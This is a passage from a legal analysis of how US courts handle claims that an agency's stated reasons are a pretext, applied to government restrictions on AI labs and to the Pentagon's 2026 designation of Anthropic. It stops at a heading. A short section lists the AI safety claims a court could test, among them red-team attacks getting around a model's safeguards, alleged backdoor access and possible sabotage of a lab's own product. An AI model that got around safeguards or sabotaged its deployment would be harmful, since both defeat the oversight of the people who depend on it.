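- In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C. rejected the argument that it could strike down an otherwise lawful emergency declaration at the border because the reasons for it were pretextual.
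- In a 2019 contract dispute, the Court of Federal Claims cited the census case in connection with a company's allegation that an agency had chosen its competitor before reviewing the bids.
- The other two are legal filings, in which challengers cited the case against an FBI decision and against a presidential ban on certain immigrants.

The Supreme Court found no comparable mismatch in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), an immigration case.

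This thin record has at least two possible explanations. Agencies may seldom invent their reasons, or challengers may seldom get the evidence to prove that they did. Boyer, who favours more access to evidence, reports in *Expanding the Administrative Record* that courts almost always refuse requests to depose officials in these cases. A refusal does not show that the agency was honest, so a low number of successful challenges would not show that agencies seldom invent their reasons.

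Early commentators expected the ruling to have limited reach, and a SCOTUSblog contributor called it "remarkably narrow and fact-specific". Nou wrote in *Census symposium* that the record made it "painfully clear" that Ross had "clumsily manufactured this story". More careful officials would be harder to catch. Judge Lin's finding for Anthropic shows that judges still find pretext, but if a challenger relies on the census case, the government will probably argue that the facts of that case were exceptional.

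### What an AI case would have to match

The majority considered its evidence together and did not make every fact a requirement. A lab or customer challenging an access restriction under the APA would be in a strong position if its case had most of these features:

- **The law limits the official's discretion.** The statute requires a finding of a particular kind of risk, for example, and does not simply allow a restriction whenever the official thinks it advisable.
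- **The agency gave one reason.** An order that rests only on cyber risk is easier to attack than one that also cites data leaks and the lab's refusal to allow inspections.
- **Officials chose the restriction before they found the reason.** Early emails discuss how to remove the model from government systems, and cyber risk first appears weeks later. An early dislike of the model is not enough by itself.
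- **They shopped for a justification.** Staff asked several offices for a warning about the model, on unrelated grounds, until one agreed. Consulting a testing body about a known concern is ordinary.
- **The office that supplied the reason showed little interest in it.** It asked for a ban because of a security flaw, then declined to discuss a fix with the lab or with the government's own testers. The government may answer that the office had already considered the fix and rejected it.
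- **The agency misdescribed its own process.** Its order presents the warning as another office's independent request, although the agency asked for the warning and helped to write it.
- **The stated reason played little part in the decision.** If officials were also annoyed with the lab but the security flaw was important to them, the restriction should survive an APA claim of pretext.
- **The court can see the documents that prove all this.** The census plaintiffs had more than 12,000 additional pages because Ross's own memo revealed a gap in the record and the government then agreed to fill it. In a national security case the equivalent emails may be classified, and officials who settle the matter by telephone may leave no emails at all.

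## What do the immigration cases add, and where do they limit the search for pretext?

The census plaintiffs won because documents showed that Wilbur Ross's explanation did not match his conduct. In four immigration disputes, officials or the presidents they served had said openly what they wanted, but the Supreme Court never struck down a decision because of those statements. Immigration cases are an imperfect guide to AI cases because Congress and the courts leave the executive unusually free to decide who may enter the country. But the rules on how an agency can repair a faulty decision come from the APA, so they apply to AI restrictions too.

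### The entry ban and its third version

In December 2015, as a candidate, Donald Trump called for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". A week after taking office in January 2017, he suspended entry from seven mainly Muslim countries for 90 days. Courts blocked the order. In a second order in March, he required a worldwide review of how well the US could vet foreign visitors and suspended entry from six of those countries for 90 days in the meantime. Trial courts in Maryland and Hawaii blocked that order too, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Hawaii*, but the justices let it apply to people without genuine ties to the US.

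In September 2017, after the review, Trump issued a third version with no end date. It restricted entry from eight countries, including North Korea and Venezuela. Hawaii and others argued that it exceeded the President's powers under immigration law and violated the First Amendment by targeting a religion. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments 5–4.

The argument about the President's powers failed because the law lets him suspend the entry of any foreigners whenever he finds that their entry would harm US interests. On the claim of religious discrimination, Chief Justice John Roberts drew on a 1972 decision. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Trump v. Hawaii* explains that this decision asked only whether the executive had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for keeping a foreigner out. Roberts was willing to assume that he could look further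 and considered Trump's statements, but said the Court would uphold the ban if it could "reasonably be understood to result from a justification independent of unconstitutional grounds".

In *Hawaii*, the majority asked whether security could plausibly explain the policy, whatever Trump had wanted. A challenger can therefore prove a bad motive and still lose under this test. The majority in the census case instead asked whether the Voting Rights Act was Ross's real reason.

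The third version was much easier to defend on that basis than the first. Roberts cited the worldwide review and noted that Congress or earlier administrations had already identified the listed countries as security risks. The ban covered about 8% of the world's Muslims, and the government had dropped three mainly Muslim countries from the list since January 2017.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought the review could not erase the ban's original purpose. She wrote that the majority had accepted a discriminatory policy "all in the name of a superficial claim of national security". Trump had called the second order a "watered down" version of the first. The government refused to release its 17-page report on the review. Roberts replied that a report's length is a poor measure of its substance.

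Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, wanted to know how officials were applying the ban. If they were giving waivers to people who posed no danger, that would support the security reason, but if they were not, the ban would look more like the one Trump had promised in 2015. Breyer cited figures showing that two of 6,555 eligible applicants received waivers in the first month, and he would have sent the case back for the trial court to investigate. His approach would suit AI restrictions well. If an agency promises that vetted users can still get a model and then vets nobody, a judge hearing a constitutional claim could reasonably doubt the agency's stated reason.

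The American Constitution Society's *Trump v. Hawaii and the Future of Presidential Power over Immigration* calls the majority's test "toothless". The test is indeed hard for challengers to overcome, but it may apply narrowly. Chief Justice Roberts based it on the President's power to exclude foreigners, so a US company suing over restrictions on its own product can argue that the test doesn't apply. In 2026, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the test covers even foreigners already in the country.

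### Ending DACA with too few reasons

In 2012 the Obama administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). It let certain people who had entered the country unlawfully as children apply for two years' protection from deportation and for permission to work. About 700,000 people used it. In September 2017 the Attorney General advised that DACA was illegal, and Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended it the next day. Her memo relied on his advice and on court rulings against a related programme.

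The Supreme Court overturned Duke's decision 5–4 in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Roberts, writing for the majority, found that Duke had not considered keeping DACA's protection from deportation while ending the benefits that came with it, such as work permits. The courts that blocked the related programme had objected mainly to its benefits. Duke also failed to consider how people had relied on DACA when they enrolled in degree courses, started careers and bought homes.

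The government argued that DACA recipients could not rely on a two-year permission that expressly gave them no rights. Roberts answered that this might make their reliance less important, but that Duke still had to consider it. Businesses that built products on an AI model could use this point even if their contracts let the lab withdraw the model at short notice. The government would probably cite the e-cigarette case, in which the Supreme Court did not count expectations about enforcement as serious reliance. That reply is weaker if an agency had formally approved the model, as the government had done for each DACA recipient.

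In June 2018, nine months after Duke's memo, her successor Kirstjen Nielsen issued another memo that added policy reasons, including a wish to show that the government would enforce immigration law consistently. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), an agency whose reasons fall short may either explain its original reasoning more fully or take new action. Because Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, the Court held her to Duke's reasons and disregarded most of her memo as post hoc rationalization.

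Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed. The Federalist Society reports that he thought Nielsen's memo reasonably explained the decision and that the Court should have focused on it. He thought the rule against post hoc rationalizations applied to arguments that lawyers invent in court, not to explanations from a department head such as Nielsen. Roberts replied that late justifications make courts and challengers "chase a moving target". *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (Eidelson, 2020) defends Roberts on this point, though Eidelson co-wrote a brief for some of the challengers.

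Kavanaugh had a practical point, because Nielsen could have had the Court consider her own reasons by announcing a new decision. But she would then have had to take responsibility for ending DACA and weigh the harm to people who depended on it.

The challengers also argued that the government had ended DACA out of hostility to Latinos. Eight justices rejected this claim, and only Sotomayor would have let it go ahead. The challengers needed facts suggesting that a discriminatory purpose was a motivating factor. Roberts, writing for four justices on this issue, noted that Latinos made up a large share of people in the country unlawfully, so ending any such programme would affect them most. He found Trump's critical remarks about Latinos "remote in time and made in unrelated contexts". The challengers had not identified similar remarks by Duke or the Attorney General, the officials most directly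 responsible for the decision.

### A second decision on "Remain in Mexico"

In 2019 the first Trump administration began sending some migrants who had arrived through Mexico back there to wait for their US immigration hearings. Joe Biden promised during his campaign to end the policy, and his Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, did so on 1 June 2021. Texas and Missouri sued. In August a federal judge in Texas ordered the government to restart the policy, partly because he thought Mayorkas had explained his decision badly.

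The government appealed, but Mayorkas also issued a new decision on 29 October, eleven weeks after the judge's ruling, with a much longer explanation. He accepted that the policy had probably reduced migration but concluded that it did so by "imposing substantial and unjustifiable human costs" (quoted in the National Immigration Forum's *Review of the Supreme Court's 2021-2022 Immigration Cases*, 2022).

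On appeal, the Fifth Circuit (2021) refused to treat this as a new decision. It held that it was reviewing the June decision, not one of the department's "ever-growing collection of MPP memos" (MPP stands for Migrant Protection Protocols, the policy's official name). The court also doubted that Mayorkas had approached the question with an open mind.

The Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). Roberts held that Mayorkas, unlike Nielsen, had made a new decision, because he had cancelled his first memo and considered the matter again. As in the census case, an earlier preference for the result did not count against the decision, but this time Roberts saw no mismatch between the decision and the reason given for it.

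The case then went back to the trial judge, who had to review the October decision under the APA (Faegre Drinker, 2022). In December 2022 he put that decision on hold as well, because he thought Mayorkas had probably not dealt properly with the policy's success in deterring migrants.

### Can a new order clean up an old one?

| Dispute | What the government did after its first decision | How the Supreme Court treated the later document |
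|---|---|---|
| Entry ban | Issued a new proclamation after a worldwide review | Judged the new version, but also considered Trump's earlier statements |
| DACA | Kept the decision and added reasons nine months later | Disregarded most of the new reasons |
| "Remain in Mexico" | Cancelled the decision and made a new one | Treated it as a separate decision with its own reasons |

Suppose an agency head bans an AI model from government systems the day after the lab's chief executive criticises the President. The lab sues. Two months later the agency tests the model, finds a serious security flaw, hears the lab's response and issues a new ban. Under *Biden v. Texas*, a judge hearing an APA claim would review the second ban on the reasons the agency gave for it, and would not find it suspicious merely because it reached the same result as the first.

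This rule is sensible if the flaw is real, because putting a vulnerable model back into government systems makes nobody safer, even if officials first banned it out of spite. But the rule also means that the government may face few consequences for a pretextual first order. By the time a judge reaches the case, the lab may have lost two months of sales and its customers' goodwill, and the agency will be defending a much better order.

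A challenger can still attack the second order as contrived. In *Biden v. Texas* the Court looked for a mismatch between the agency's decision and its stated reasons and did not find one, so judges can do the same when they review other second decisions. If emails show that the agency told its testers what to find, the census case should apply to the new ban as it would have to the old one. An APA claim of pretext will probably fail if the testers worked independently and the agency head took their findings seriously.

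Constitutional claims give the lab more room to argue pretext, because a court may ask whether the original motive survived. In 2005 the Supreme Court considered two Kentucky counties that had posted the Ten Commandments in their courthouses. After being sued, the counties changed the displays twice, and the final version surrounded the Commandments with documents such as the Declaration of Independence. The Court still found a religious purpose, based on the history of the displays. Sotomayor relied on that decision in *Hawaii*, without success. A lab can argue that the Kentucky case fits its situation better, since that case did not involve foreigners or immigration powers. The government would answer that a security test, unlike new documents on a courthouse wall, gives officials new information.

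Time helps an agency only if officials use it to reconsider. Nielsen had nine months and still lost, because she defended a decision that Duke had made overnight. Mayorkas took eleven weeks, addressed the main evidence against him and got a fresh review in court. A lab should therefore look at what the agency did between its two orders. New tests, a meeting with the lab's engineers or changes to the restriction would suggest that the agency reconsidered, while a longer memo that cites only the old evidence would suggest that it didn't.

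### The end of Temporary Protected Status

Temporary Protected Status (TPS) lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the US for renewable periods of six to 18 months. On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's second term began, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas extended it for Venezuelans until October 2026. Department staff began drafting a cancellation of the extension on 24 January, the day before the Senate confirmed Kristi Noem as Secretary. She signed it on 28 January. By then staff were drafting an order to end the Venezuelans' status altogether, which she signed on 1 February.

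In *National TPS Alliance v. Noem* (2026), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled unanimously that Noem had acted unlawfully, including when she shortened an extension for Haitians. The panel relied entirely on the TPS statute, which does not let a Secretary cancel an extension partway through, and did not decide whether her reasons were a pretext.

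Judge Salvador Mendoza wrote separately that he would also have found pretext, and Judge Kim Wardlaw joined that part of his opinion. Noem had said that the Venezuelan extension caused confusion because it merged two registration systems. Mendoza pointed out that she could have separated them again. The only report on Venezuela in the administrative record was one that the previous administration had prepared in August 2024 to support an extension. On the day Noem approved the cancellation, her staff were told to "focus on any improvements in Venezuela".

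Mendoza then turned to public statements, in a part of his opinion that neither colleague joined. On 2 February 2025, Noem told a television interviewer that Venezuela had emptied its prisons and mental health facilities into the US, "so we are ending that extension". Mendoza thought this was her real reason for ending it. The government argued that the court should disregard such remarks because they were outside the formal record or, in some cases, officials had made them before taking office.

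The ruling brought Venezuelans no immediate relief, as Bloomberg Government reported in *DHS Illegally Ended Venezuelan Migrant Status, 9th Cir. Says*. Interim Supreme Court orders from May and October 2025 already let the government end their status while the case continued. The Court gave almost no explanation for those orders, and the Ninth Circuit did not treat them as deciding whether Noem had acted lawfully.

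In *Mullin v. Doe* (25 June 2026), which concerned the end of Temporary Protected Status (TPS) for Syrians and Haitians, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that courts cannot hear Administrative Procedure Act claims about such decisions. The TPS statute bars judicial review of "any determination" about giving a country TPS, extending it or ending it. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, read those words to cover every step leading to the decision.

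Kagan, dissenting with Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have let courts check whether the Secretary had followed the required procedure. The statute told Noem to consult other agencies about conditions in each country. Her department asked the State Department, which replied only that it had "no foreign policy concerns". Kagan warned that courts could now do nothing even if a future Secretary admitted to consulting nobody. Alito thought Congress could deal with serious abuses itself, for instance through the department's budget.

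The decision quickly undid earlier rulings. According to FindLaw, an appeals court reversed an order that had postponed the end of TPS for Ethiopians. On 5 October the Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment in *Mullin v. National TPS Alliance* (2026) and told it to reconsider the case. The challengers had not opposed this. Mendoza's opinion, which was never binding, had supported the vacated judgment.

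A lab should therefore check the statute behind an AI restriction for a similar clause before it spends money looking for pretext. If the statute has one, a court might be unable to consider evidence of pretext under the APA, even emails as damaging as those in the census case. The lab might still have a constitutional claim. The majority in *Mullin* did not decide whether the TPS clause blocks such claims, though Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it does.

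### How much public statements prove

The Haitian plaintiffs in *Mullin* claimed that the decision to end their status was unconstitutional because race was a motivating factor. Trump had asked why the US took people from "shithole countries" such as Haiti instead of Norway or Sweden, and had said that Haitians were eating people's pets. A trial judge found that racial hostility had probably played a part in the decision.

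Alito disagreed, writing that none of the remarks was "overtly racial" and that all of them could reflect views on immigration unrelated to race. The challengers had also argued that Noem's decisions were "preordained", because she had ended TPS for all 13 countries that came up for review. Alito thought this showed that the administration disliked TPS itself, which was a race-neutral explanation.

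Kagan replied that both could be true. Under the test Alito assumed for the sake of argument, race only had to be one motive among several. Her argument was stronger, because a general dislike of TPS does not rule out a particular hostility to Haitians. Guttentag (2026), in *Sanitized and Unreviewable*, accuses the majority of whitewashing Trump's remarks. The ruling was only a prediction about whether the claim would succeed, but government lawyers will cite it when a challenger relies on heated political language.

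The most useful statement for a lab is one made around the time of the decision, in which the decision-maker gives a forbidden reason for it. "We cut them off because of what their chief executive said about the President" would be strong evidence of retaliation. "They are arrogant and reckless" is much weaker, since an official who honestly thought the lab's model was dangerous might say the same. A hostile remark the President made a year earlier about something else would probably carry little weight unless the lab could connect it to the agency's decision.

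Alito's argument about preordained decisions is a problem for a lab that brings both an APA claim and a retaliation claim. In her official notice, Noem said that conditions in Syria had improved enough for people to return. If the statute had allowed an APA claim, evidence that her real reason was the administration's dislike of TPS would have helped the challengers under the census case. In the constitutional claim, the same evidence helped the government, because dislike of a programme is not racial discrimination.

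The same could happen to a lab that argues officials had always meant to bring every frontier model under government control and used a security flaw as an excuse. That argument would support the lab's claim that the security reason was contrived, but would also give the government an explanation unrelated to the lab's speech. The government could not easily use that explanation if it had restricted only one lab and left equally risky rivals alone.

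## How far do courts trust a national-security reason aimed at one company?

Judges defer heavily to the government when it predicts a security threat, but much less when it describes a document, applies a statute or decides whether to hear from the company before acting. The companies that won the cases below won on issues of the second kind, and none of them had to prove pretext.

### Why judges defer, and where they stop

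Judges lack the government's secret intelligence and know little about topics such as how a foreign military acquires technology. They also risk more harm by wrongly clearing a real threat than by wrongly keeping a company on a blacklist. The company loses money, but no later ruling can undo the damage from a real threat. The Supreme Court wrote in 1981, in a line Donohue quotes, that national-security matters are "rarely proper subjects for judicial intervention".

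Federal judges in Washington, D.C., who hear many of these cases, describe their review of security decisions as "extremely deferential". They still check several things:

- **Statutory limits.** The law must cover this company and this kind of restriction.
- **Required findings.** If Congress told the official to find a particular fact, the official must have found it.
- **Basic process.** The company may have a constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond.
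- **Some evidence.** The file must contain enough for a reasonable person to accept the finding. This is a low bar.

The right to basic process can survive even where Congress leaves a decision entirely to the executive.

### The right to see the case and answer it

Ralls, a US company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy installation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that screens foreign purchases of US businesses, concluded that the deal threatened national security. President Barack Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. A statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision.

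Judge Karen Henderson held in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) that a court could still review how the President had reached his decision against Ralls. Ralls owned the wind farm projects outright under state law, so the government could not take them away without due process. Ralls had made a presentation to the committee but had never seen the evidence against it. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the appeals court required the government to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, and the President could have reached the same result after hearing Ralls's response.

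The rule came from two cases about terrorist designations. In 2001 the same appeals court held, in a case brought by the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), that the State Department must give this kind of notice before it labels a group a terrorist organisation, unless it shows a particular need to delay the notice. In 2010 the court held that the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), which had been able to submit evidence, should also have had a chance to answer the unclassified file before the decision became final.

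In August 2026 the court applied the rule to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon publishes a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the US, and listed companies cannot receive Pentagon contracts or certain federal funds. It listed Hesai in January 2024. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon cancelled that listing and immediately issued a new one, with additional evidence that Hesai had not seen.

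In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Bradley Garcia rejected the government's argument that national security excused it from giving Hesai notice. The government said a company with advance warning might conceal its ownership or move assets into new firms. Hesai was publicly traded and already knew the Pentagon was interested in it, so Garcia could not see what a further warning would have led it to hide. He also refused to treat the failure to give notice as harmless just because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have submitted.

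But Garcia left the label in force while the Pentagon repeated the process, as his court had done in both terrorism cases. The Pentagon had in any case put Hesai on its new list in June 2026.

DJI, the drone maker, had lost a similar claim four days earlier because of how its lawyers argued it. A company whose reputation is damaged has a right to notice only if it also loses a legal right, such as eligibility for government contracts, or suffers so much stigma that it can barely carry on its trade. Hesai relied on its lost eligibility, but DJI argued on appeal only that the label had shut it out of its trade. Garcia, who also wrote the opinion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), pointed out that DJI still led the world drone market.

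A US lab that an agency formally excludes from defence contracts could use Hesai's argument. The government's best reply would be that an emergency left no time for notice, and it would have to give specifics. If a lab planned to publish a dangerous model's weights the next morning, so that anyone could download and run it, a week's notice could defeat the purpose of the restriction. An agency that had spent months negotiating with the lab would find it harder to explain why it had no time to give notice.

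### How much evidence is enough?

The Pentagon labelled Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, a "Communist Chinese military company" in January 2021, six days before the end of Donald Trump's first term. The label would have barred Americans from holding Xiaomi's shares. The Pentagon justified it in a two-page memo that misquoted the statute and cited two facts: a Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's chief executive an award for building socialism, and Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G networks and AI.

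In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the Pentagon from labeling Xiaomi a Communist Chinese military company. He called the two facts in the Pentagon's memo "generally innocuous" (quoted in Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities*) and found that the memo never connected them to its conclusion. The government's lawyers argued that Xiaomi was "affiliated" with the Chinese military establishment because some dictionaries define the word to include a common purpose or shared characteristics. Contreras held that Xiaomi did not meet the statute's criteria. Two months later the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from its list, according to the law firm Wiley's *U.S. Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021).

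The Pentagon prepared a longer report on WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, but misread its sources. It wrote that an investment fund tied to a Chinese state aerospace group owned 5.32% of WuXi, when the web pages it cited showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company.

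The report also said that WuXi had conducted studies with a military hospital and with universities under a Chinese defence agency's supervision. All of this came from one table of research approvals, which listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. The same table listed the University of Michigan in a more direct role. Judge James Boasberg wrote in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that, by the report's logic, Michigan could be a Chinese military company too.

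Boasberg blocked the label while the case continues. He did not rule out that a tiny shareholding or some laboratory work might justify it, but the Pentagon would have to describe them accurately and decide for itself whether they justify the label.

The order of events could suggest pretext. The Deputy Secretary of Defense told Congress in October 2025 that WuXi belonged on the list, and the Pentagon briefly posted a one-sentence justification in February 2026, but the supporting report is dated 29 May. The government could answer that the report only records earlier work. Boasberg did not rely on the timing, because the errors were enough for him to find the label probably unlawful.

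*DJI* shows that a little evidence can be enough when an agency reads its sources correctly. A Chinese planning body had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article said that these centres receive subsidies and tax benefits. DJI's lawyers said the company had never received any assistance through this recognition, but Garcia held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had.

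The Pentagon did less well on its finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, because it had blacked out every word of the explanation. A lower court had upheld the finding by relying on arguments from the government's lawyers and on other parts of the report. Garcia held that this broke the rule against post hoc rationalizations and sent the issue back so the lower court could review the classified reasons.

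DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same Chinese recognition. Garcia answered that an agency need not investigate every similar company before it acts against one. A lab that argues unequal treatment under the APA should therefore show that the agency had already considered the lab's rivals and decided not to act against them. In a retaliation claim, unequal treatment could still help prove motive.

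### Two security reasons for one law

In August 2020, Trump used emergency economic powers to restrict dealings with TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, citing the data the app collects. Federal courts blocked the restrictions because they went beyond those powers. ByteDance then spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with the government, but officials found its proposal inadequate. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and would in effect ban it in the US unless ByteDance gave up control.

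The government defended the law by arguing that China could use TikTok to collect data on 170 million American users and could secretly change what they saw. The second reason is harder to defend under the First Amendment because it concerns the content of speech. The challengers argued that Congress would not have passed the law without the second reason, so the courts should apply their strictest test to the whole law. The appeals court applied that test and found both reasons compelling (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024).

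In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 9–0 to uphold the law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, relying only on the government's concern that China could obtain users' data. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test that requires an important government interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's informed judgment and found its fear a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

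The Court did not decide what test applies to a law with one reason that concerns speech and one that does not. It held that the challengers would lose even under their own approach, because the record supported the conclusion that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone.

This reasoning resembles the same-decision test in retaliation cases, and the government can cite it whenever it has one sound security reason and one doubtful one. But the Court was reviewing an act of Congress, and the rule against post hoc rationalizations binds only agencies. Courts can also more easily find out what motivated one agency head, who may have written revealing emails, than what motivated hundreds of legislators. And the Court stressed that a foreign adversary could exploit its control over TikTok, control it would not have over most US labs.

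The government tried twice to restrict TikTok, citing much the same national-security concern each time. It lost when the President relied on a general emergency statute, and won after Congress passed a law for that purpose.

### What separates wins from losses

Donohue argues that courts have become less willing to defer on national security. In *Xiaomi*, for example, Judge Contreras was "somewhat skeptical" that weighty security interests were at stake. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash, open-source software that hides who is sending digital currency to whom. That year the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Donohue expects this to change security cases only modestly, since few of them had depended on such deference.

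She also reports cases in which courts sided with the government. In March 2025 a judge in Washington accepted the government's factual inferences and upheld its refusal to lift sanctions. Courts still rarely overturn the military's purchasing decisions.

Donohue's evidence is persuasive on statutes, procedure and thin factual records, and the later WuXi and Hesai rulings fit it well. Much less evidence suggests that judges have begun to second-guess the government's security predictions. All nine justices declined to do so in *TikTok*, as did the appeals court majority that ruled against Anthropic.

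| Case | Legal basis | Evidence | Could the company answer first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls | Statute made the President's decision unreviewable | Court did not assess it | Yes, but without seeing the evidence | Company won access to unclassified evidence and a chance to respond |
| Xiaomi | Statute required specific ties to the Chinese state or military | Two facts in a two-page memo | Court decided the case on other grounds | Label blocked, then removed |
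| TikTok | Congress named the company | Substantial, on data collection | Yes, in long negotiations | Law upheld |
| WuXi | Statute required specific ties | Report misread its sources | It met officials but did not see the report | Label blocked while the case continues |
| DJI | Statute required specific ties | One finding supported, another blacked out | No, but it argued the wrong theory | Partial win, sent back |
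| Hesai | Statute required specific ties | Appeals court did not assess it | No | Notice violation, label left in force |

The government did best where Congress had addressed the specific company and officials had spent years on the problem. But a long review doesn't guarantee an accurate record. WuXi first briefed the Pentagon in August 2024, almost two years before its listing, and the report still confused a share of a fund with a share of a company.

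These six cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, and they leave out disputes that ended before a ruling. Donohue notes that the Pentagon has sometimes dropped a company from its list after a lawsuit but before the court ruled. It removed the chip-equipment maker Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment this way in December 2024. Published decisions may therefore understate how often a weakly supported label is removed.

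### Which AI safety claims can a court test?

Officials often support a prediction about an AI model with facts that a judge can check. If those facts are accurate and relevant, the judge will usually defer to the agency's prediction.

| Agency's claim | What a judge can check | What a judge will probably leave to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| The lab can alter the model inside a classified system | Who has technical access after installation | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
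| The model can break into industrial control systems | Which version the agency tested, and what it did | Whether the result would carry over to real plants |
| Users can get around the safeguards | How often testers succeeded | How low the success rate must be |
| A hostile state will use the model in an attack | Whether any evidence links that state to such plans or tools | How likely and how damaging an attack would be |
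| The lab cannot be trusted | Whether the events the agency cites took place, and whether the statute lets it consider them | Whether honest evidence of past conduct points to future sabotage |

The first claim in the table came up in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had based its risk assessment largely on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after installation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic undisputedly has no such access and that the Pentagon had backed away from this claim. The Pentagon's remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted.

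The government has a good argument for caution even when a model passes its tests, because testers find only the dangers they look for and a model can become more capable when someone connects it to new tools. *TikTok* supports acting before any harm occurs, since the justices did not require proof that China had already demanded Americans' data. If an agency writes that ten of its testers' 200 attacks succeeded, and that one successful attack on a water system could be catastrophic, a judge is unlikely to decide that a 5% success rate is safe enough.

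A lab should therefore concentrate on the facts behind the prediction. For example, nine of the ten successful attacks may have used a version the lab never released, or the testers may have switched off a safeguard that customers cannot. Either error would resemble the one in *WuXi*. If the order gives no facts and just declares the model a threat, the lab can rely on *Xiaomi*, as long as the statute requires a finding that a court can review.

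Deference to predictions also makes pretext harder to detect. If an official who wants to punish a lab claims that its model contains a backdoor, engineers can check. Claiming that the lab might one day sabotage its own product is safer, because a judge cannot test that prediction directly. The judge can still ask what the official knew about the lab at the time and whether the government acted as if it believed the threat was real.

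## Why did two courts disagree about the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic?

On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Such a designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive procurement. In August, Judge Lin struck down the § 3252 designation. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one.

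Section 4713 is the broader statute, and the Pentagon could win under it without showing that Anthropic was hostile. But both courts also had to decide whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, and they reached opposite conclusions from largely the same events.

### A contract dispute becomes a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the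 model.

The Pentagon accepted the limits at first, and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. Their emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

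Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. That same month, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

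Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

The next afternoon, President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

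### The wording of the two statutes

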